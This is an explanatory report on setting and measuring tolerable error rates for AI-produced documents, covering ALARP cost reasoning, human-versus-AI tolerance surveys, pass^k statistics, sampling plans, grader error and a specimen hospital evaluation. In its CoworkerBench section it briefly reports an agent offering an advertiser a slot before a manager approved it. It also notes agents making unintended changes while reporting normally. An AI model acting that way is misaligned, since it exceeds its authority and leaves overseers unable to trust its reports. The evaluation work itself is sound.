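| First | $100,000 | $400,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Second | $100,000 | $80,000 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Third | $100,000 | $16,000 | 1 in 6.25 million |

The break-even formula would justify only the first check. The second costs slightly more than it saves, but ALARP would still require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the saving. The third costs over six times as much as it saves, and the hospital would have a good case for leaving it out. If an organisation is willing to spend up to three times the expected saving, its break-even rate falls to a third, for example from one in 2,000 to one in 6,000.

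HSE also expects organisations to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates. So a hospital couldn't drop a customary pharmacist's check just because it had calculated a low risk.

That safeguard matters because the calculation relies on a guess about how often errors cause harm. If one in 100 critical errors causes a death, rather than one in 1,000, every limit in the table of medication lists becomes ten times stricter. HSE's numbers also apply only to deaths, so someone setting a limit for financial loss or wrongful imprisonment has to decide how much of that harm is tolerable.

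An organisation can also start from a tolerated total, such as one death in 20 years across all its patients. Doubling the number of documents it produces then halves the tolerable error rate, which matters because AI makes documents so cheap to produce. A limit on each person's risk, however, doesn't tighten if the extra documents go to new patients.

### Comparing AI with a competent professional

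If AI is required to match a competent professional, no one has to put a price on harm or decide how much of it to tolerate. But the error rate people already have may be too high. The rate of quotation errors in medical journals, for example, is too high to be a good target.

The comparison should also cover finished work, including what people do with the AI's output. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) simulates nurses who receive AI advice that is right 90% of the time. The predicted error rate ranges from 5% for experienced nurses on simple tasks to 9% for novices on complex ones. When the AI is right only half the time, the range is 21% to 41%, partly because the simulated nurses rely on bad advice almost as much as on good advice. Although these are predictions from a model of behaviour, not observations of nurses, the same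 tool could plausibly meet a human standard in one ward and fail it in another.

The same average error rate can carry different risks. Suppose a team of clerks and an AI system each get 1% of 10,000 pension letters wrong. The clerks' 100 errors will probably have many causes and affect many kinds of people, while the AI's could all come from misreading one rule, so that every widow with a certain kind of pension receives too little. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* distinguishes such systematic errors from random ones.

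Safety regulators treat concentrated harm more strictly than the average number of deaths would suggest. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of only one death per century.

Repeated errors are easier to correct once someone notices them. After discovering the misread pension rule, staff can find and correct every affected letter, whereas discovering one clerk's slip does little to help find the others. The danger is greatest when the errors are hard to notice and the organisation sends out thousands of documents before anyone spots them.

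Errors that are hard to notice can also justify a stricter limit for drafts. Suppose people and an AI system both make errors in 2% of items, but reviewers catch 80% of the people's errors and only 50% of the AI's. After review, the residual error rate is 0.4% for the people's work and 1% for the AI's. To match the people's finished work, the AI's drafts would need an error rate of 0.8%.

### Is a stricter standard for AI a bias?

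Several studies have found that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from professionals. A radiology department in Copenhagen studied the question after its new algorithm for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept in such diagnoses from people, and then from AI. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

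The survey was informal and covered only 44 people, including secretaries, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one participant, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap by roughly a quarter.

The algorithm had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, and people had made errors in 10% to 14% of similar cases. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to people's actual error rate, while their limit for AI would have ruled out an algorithm that did about as well. Some of these errors may be disagreements between experts, who can reach different conclusions from the same X-ray.

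Other research suggests that this attitude isn't limited to hospital staff. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They felt that people naturally make mistakes but that technology in healthcare should not. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Respondents underestimated how often algorithms err when predicting loan defaults and reoffending, and would accept even fewer errors than they estimated. A limit based on such answers could rule out tools already in use, even if the alternative were worse.

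Two of the Swedish participants gave a good reason for a stricter standard, which is that AI could repeat an error systematically, with catastrophic results, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Lenskjold and colleagues note that a typical approved algorithm is "locked", so it gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one and can't learn from a mistake. But they also suggest less defensible reasons, such as fearing for one's job and being more willing to forgive a colleague one likes.

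Unclear liability is a weaker argument for a lower error rate. The Copenhagen algorithm was intended to assist a clinician, but the department used it to direct patients to treatment without immediate supervision, although a specialist read every X-ray later. If a patient had been harmed in the meantime, the department and the manufacturer could have blamed each other. A patient who can't get compensation loses more from the same error, which justifies a somewhat stricter limit. But it is better to decide in advance who is liable, as courts do when they hold lawyers responsible for everything they sign.

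A stricter limit for AI than for professionals is reasonable to the extent that AI errors in a particular kind of document are more harmful, more concentrated or harder to catch. A limit stricter than that harms the people it is meant to protect. If an AI system makes serious errors in 9% of cases and the available professionals make them in 12%, with equally serious results, a department that sets a 7% limit for AI has to use the professionals instead. This exposes three more patients in every hundred to a serious error.

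## How should evaluations report errors so that document risk can be read from them?

A hospital that tolerates a critical error in one discharge summary out of 200 still has to find out whether a particular AI system meets that limit. Most published evaluations don't show this, because they report an average score, and two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to a program. In each run, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to do the task. A program compares the resulting database with the correct one, and the run fails if any required change is wrong or missing, or if the agent changed anything else. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

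| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score. But Astra usually either passes a task every time or fails it every time, while Kimi K3 passes nearly every task occasionally but few of them reliably. An office could find out which tasks Astra handles well and leave the rest to people, but it would have to check almost every result from Kimi K3.

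### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where someone can easily pick out the right attempt, such as code that comes with tests. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters more when someone will use one version without comparing several.

If a model succeeds in s of N attempts at a task, the unbiased estimates are

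pass@k = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three attempts, 120 contain only successes and 120 contain only failures. Pass^3 is therefore 10.5% and pass@3 is 89.5%. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

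The order of those two steps greatly affects the result. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.89% for GPT-6 Astra. Raising its average success rate of 58.31% to the 20th power, which assumes that all runs are independent, would give about 0.002%.

Astra's 46.89% is slightly too high. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 36% of a pass. They preferred this because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed every time, which is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi K3 (reported as 17.6%). Their 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 exactly matches the unbiased estimate, so the published ranking probably mixes two methods.

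*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in work that depends on other people. An agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with another AI model playing its colleagues. It passes a task only if it meets every check. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% all three times.

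In one task, the agent rearranged a television schedule correctly in all three runs, but in two of them it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. Pass@3 counts this task as solved. The advertiser would see only one workday's emails, and a later correction doesn't undo the offer.

### Repeated runs are not different documents

Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task, so it can't show how errors are distributed across the items in one document. A model that summarizes the same contract 20 times and gets one date wrong each time has a pass^20 of zero, whether the summary contains 10 items or 500.

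Pass^k measures the chance of completing the same task k times in a row, not the chance that a batch of different documents is clean. The 46.89% therefore applies to an office that repeats one task 20 times. If an office instead gave Astra 20 tasks chosen at random from a large supply like those in Thinkingbox, the chance that it would complete all of them would be about 0.002%, because each new task could be one that it always fails.

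The single-run pass rate is the measure closest to the clean-document rate when each task produces one document and the grader fails it for any error of the stated severity. Harvey's legal benchmark comes close to this because it uses all-pass grading. Repeated runs can still show whether a second draft would expose a model's errors or only repeat them.

### What to report

A useful report starts with the clean-document rate for each level of severity, including the share of documents with no critical error and the share with no error above cosmetic. It should state the number of documents tested for each rate. It should also give the per-item error rate, since OpenAI's paired figures for claims and answers showed that either rate is a poor predictor of the other.

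The report should also show how many documents had no errors, one error, two to four errors, and so on. Readers can then see whether errors cluster, and work out the expected number of corrections and the chance that a document needs any.

Evaluations should also report results separately by document length. A buyer whose contracts run to 80 pages learns little from an average dominated by three-page letters. Three or four length bands are sufficient if each contains enough documents to estimate its failure rate.

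Evaluations should count omissions and commissions separately, because the same change to a system can affect them differently. Barres and colleagues wrote separate checks for what the agent must do and what it must not do. Giving models more time to reason cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. In Thinkingbox, 25% of 79,853 failed runs lacked a required change and 43% contained an unintended one. Most of these failures would have been easy to overlook, because in 67% of the failed runs the agent had changed a record, ended the conversation normally, and received no error from its last tool.

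A report should give error rates for both drafts and released documents. The draft rate shows how much work reviewers will have. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The rate for released documents should include any errors that reviewers introduced.

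Finally, the report should explain how the evaluators chose the documents. CoworkerBench kept 100 of 3,354 generated tasks, all of which at least one of four models had failed. This selection makes the benchmark better at separating strong models, but it also makes the 68.2% weak evidence of how often the same agent would complete an ordinary day's work.

### How many documents does a low limit require?

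The independence formula also works for whole documents. If each document has a probability p of failing, the chance that n documents all pass falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if evaluators test n documents and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Confirming a limit of 1% takes about 300 documents with no failures, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If Astra passed a task 20 times out of 20, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

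A test that allows no failures will often reject good systems. In acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, an inspector tests a sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a fixed number of defects. The table gives sampling plans for a 0.1% limit, each with a 5% chance of accepting a system that fails exactly 0.1% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Documents to test | Chance of accepting a system that fails 0.05% of the time |
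|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% |

The plan that tests the fewest documents would reject nearly four out of five systems whose error rate is half the limit. To have a fair chance of passing, a developer has to either test far more documents or build a system with an error rate well below the limit.

Few organisations test on this scale before they relax human review. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service has three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages as follows.

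| Patients | Review by physicians | Highest failure rate compatible with flawless results so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% at the end of the stage |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% at the end of the stage |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the number reviewed |

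To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If the agreement target allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, a system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time still has about an 18% chance of meeting it. Having no serious adverse events in 100 patients is also compatible with a true rate of one in 33.

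The third stage would take a long time to support a much lower limit. To reach 3,000 reviewed prescriptions through the 10% sample, Nolla would have to issue about 25,000 more after the first 500. The pilot lasts 12 months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

None of this makes the pilot reckless, since acne treatment is fairly low-risk, as the company argues, and reviewing every case with a side effect should catch some failures that a random sample would miss. But the numbers 100 and 500 can only show that the system doesn't fail often, not that serious failures are rare.

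Utah's earlier pilot reviews more cases. It lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If those are totals for all the drugs, finding no errors would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. An error that affects only one rarely prescribed drug could still be missed.

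### Why the document is the unit to count

If an evaluator checks 50 documents with 200 items each and finds 100 of the 10,000 items wrong, the error rate is 1%. Treating the items as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. That interval is much too narrow if errors cluster within documents, because the sample has only 50 documents and a few bad ones could account for most of the errors.

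Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the correct uncertainty for a benchmark with repeated runs of each task. The same mathematics applies to documents if errors are independent once we know a document's own error rate, as in the beta-binomial model. The variance of the measured error rate is then

(v + w/m) / M

where M is the number of documents and m the number of items in each. The variance of error rates between documents is v, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over documents, where p is a document's error rate. Checking more items per document shrinks only the second term, whereas checking more documents shrinks both.

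In Milletarì and Kundu's example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each have an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives only 2.5 points.

For the 50 documents, a correlation of 0.05 between items makes the standard error 3.3 times as large and widens the interval to about 0.35% to 1.65%. The 10,000 items then give only as much precision as about 900 independent items. If the evaluator checked 20 items in each of 500 documents, the same amount of work would give an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%. However, checking only part of each document can't directly show how many documents are error-free.

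A simple way to get the interval right is to resample whole documents at random, with all their items, and measure how much the result varies. Li and colleagues do this with tasks, keeping all 20 runs of a task together. The same problem can arise among test documents when they share source files, as the hard tasks in OfficeEditBench did.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the system

Evaluators often use an AI model as a grader to look for errors, because having people check thousands of documents is expensive. A grader's sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct items it doesn't flag.

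Suppose 0.5% of items are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Among 10,000 items, 50 are wrong and the grader flags 40 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 correct items. About 29% of the flagged items are actually wrong, and the apparent error rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true one. If a single flag fails a document, as in all-pass grading, this grader would fail 87% of flawless documents with 200 items.

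If the evaluator knows both rates, this formula recovers the true error rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the estimated true error rate is (0.01395 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 0.5%. But this estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 98.7%, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of 0.12%, and at 99.3% it would imply 0.88%. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the evaluator would need about 38,000 items known to be correct.

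Having people check every item the grader flags is usually better. In the example, they would look at about 140 items instead of 10,000 and confirm 40 errors. Dividing 40 by the grader's sensitivity (0.8, measured with planted errors) gives an estimate of 50 errors in total. They should also check a random sample of the items the grader passed, as lawyers do with discarded documents.

An audit of Thinkingbox's simulated user shows how uncertain an error rate can remain after human review. Two AI models checked 19,390 of its messages for invented or contradictory claims and flagged 6.3%. Li and colleagues then had two people review 60 flagged messages and 60 that had passed. Each person confirmed only about half of the flags, which suggests that around 3% of all messages were correctly flagged. Both agreed with all 60 passes, but by the 3/n rule, up to 5% of the other passed messages could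 still contain a problem. The true error rate could therefore be from about 3% to 8%.

Graders can also be too lenient. Barres and colleagues had people review 150 CoworkerBench runs. The AI judge had passed eight runs that the reviewers failed and agreed with them on the rest, so the benchmark's pass rates are probably a few points too high.

That judge used a list of specific checks for each task. When Barres and colleagues asked five models, without such a list, whether the agent had handled the workday well, four of them flagged only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed. A report should therefore describe what the grader checked for and how often it wrongly passed or wrongly failed work.

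### A specimen report

The following figures are for an invented system that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The evaluators randomly selected 3,000 patients from a year's discharges and used one summary for each. Before seeing any drafts, clinicians listed the facts that each summary had to contain. Ward doctors reviewed the drafts during their normal work, and other clinicians compared each draft and its reviewed version with the patient's record. These clinicians found 95% of the critical errors that the evaluators had planted in a separate set of summaries.

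| Measure | Drafts | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a critical error of any kind | 60 (2.0%; 95% interval 1.5–2.6%) | 9 (0.30%; 0.14–0.57%) |
| Summaries with a critical false statement | 36 (1.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Summaries with a critical omission | 27 (0.9%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| Summaries with no error above cosmetic | 2,160 (72%) | 2,610 (87%) |
| Summaries with 1 error / 2–4 errors / 5 or more | 420 / 330 / 90 | 270 / 105 / 15 |
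| Wrong items, out of 240,000 present | 1,250 (0.52%) | 300 (0.13%) |
| Missing items, out of 150,000 required | 690 (0.46%) | 340 (0.23%) |
| Critical errors in summaries with under 50 items | 8 of 1,000 summaries (0.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Critical errors in summaries with 50–100 items | 19 of 1,200 summaries (1.6%) | 3 (0.25%) |
| Critical errors in summaries with over 100 items | 33 of 800 summaries (4.1%) | 5 (0.6%) |

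A hospital that tolerates a critical error in one summary out of 200, or 0.5%, can use this table to check whether the system meets that limit. After review, nine of 3,000 summaries still had a critical error. That is a rate of 0.30%, but with a sample of this size the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 0.52%, so the system narrowly fails. Summaries with over 100 items account for more than half of the remaining critical errors, so the hospital could use the system only for shorter summaries or send the long ones to a second reviewer. Review also corrected 76% of the wrong items but only 51% of the omissions, so giving the ward doctors the list of required facts might help more than asking them to read more carefully.

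Rabanser and colleagues propose different measures for AI agents, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their twelve metrics cover four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures could do. They applied the metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy.

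Most of these twelve metrics describe how an agent behaves rather than how often its work is flawed. The measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails a task gets the same perfect score on it as one that always succeeds. A hospital couldn't use this score to work out the probability that a document fails. None of the twelve metrics covers length, omissions or errors left after human review.

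The two approaches agree more on severity. Rabanser and colleagues give each task with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. To get a safety score, they multiply the frequency of violations by their average weight and subtract the result from one. They keep this score out of the overall average, because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and otherwise behaves safely would still score well. But the safety score can also hide a grave violation, since one violation of weight 1 in 100 tasks gives the same 99% as four of weight 0.25. The specimen report avoids this by counting critical errors separately.

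The tests of changed conditions that Rabanser and colleagues ran would be a good addition to the specimen report. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random, and altered the format of the data. Many models performed well when tools failed but did worse when instructions were reworded. The 3,000 discharge summaries all came from one hospital group with one set of instructions, so the same system could have a different error rate at another hospital that wrote its own instructions.
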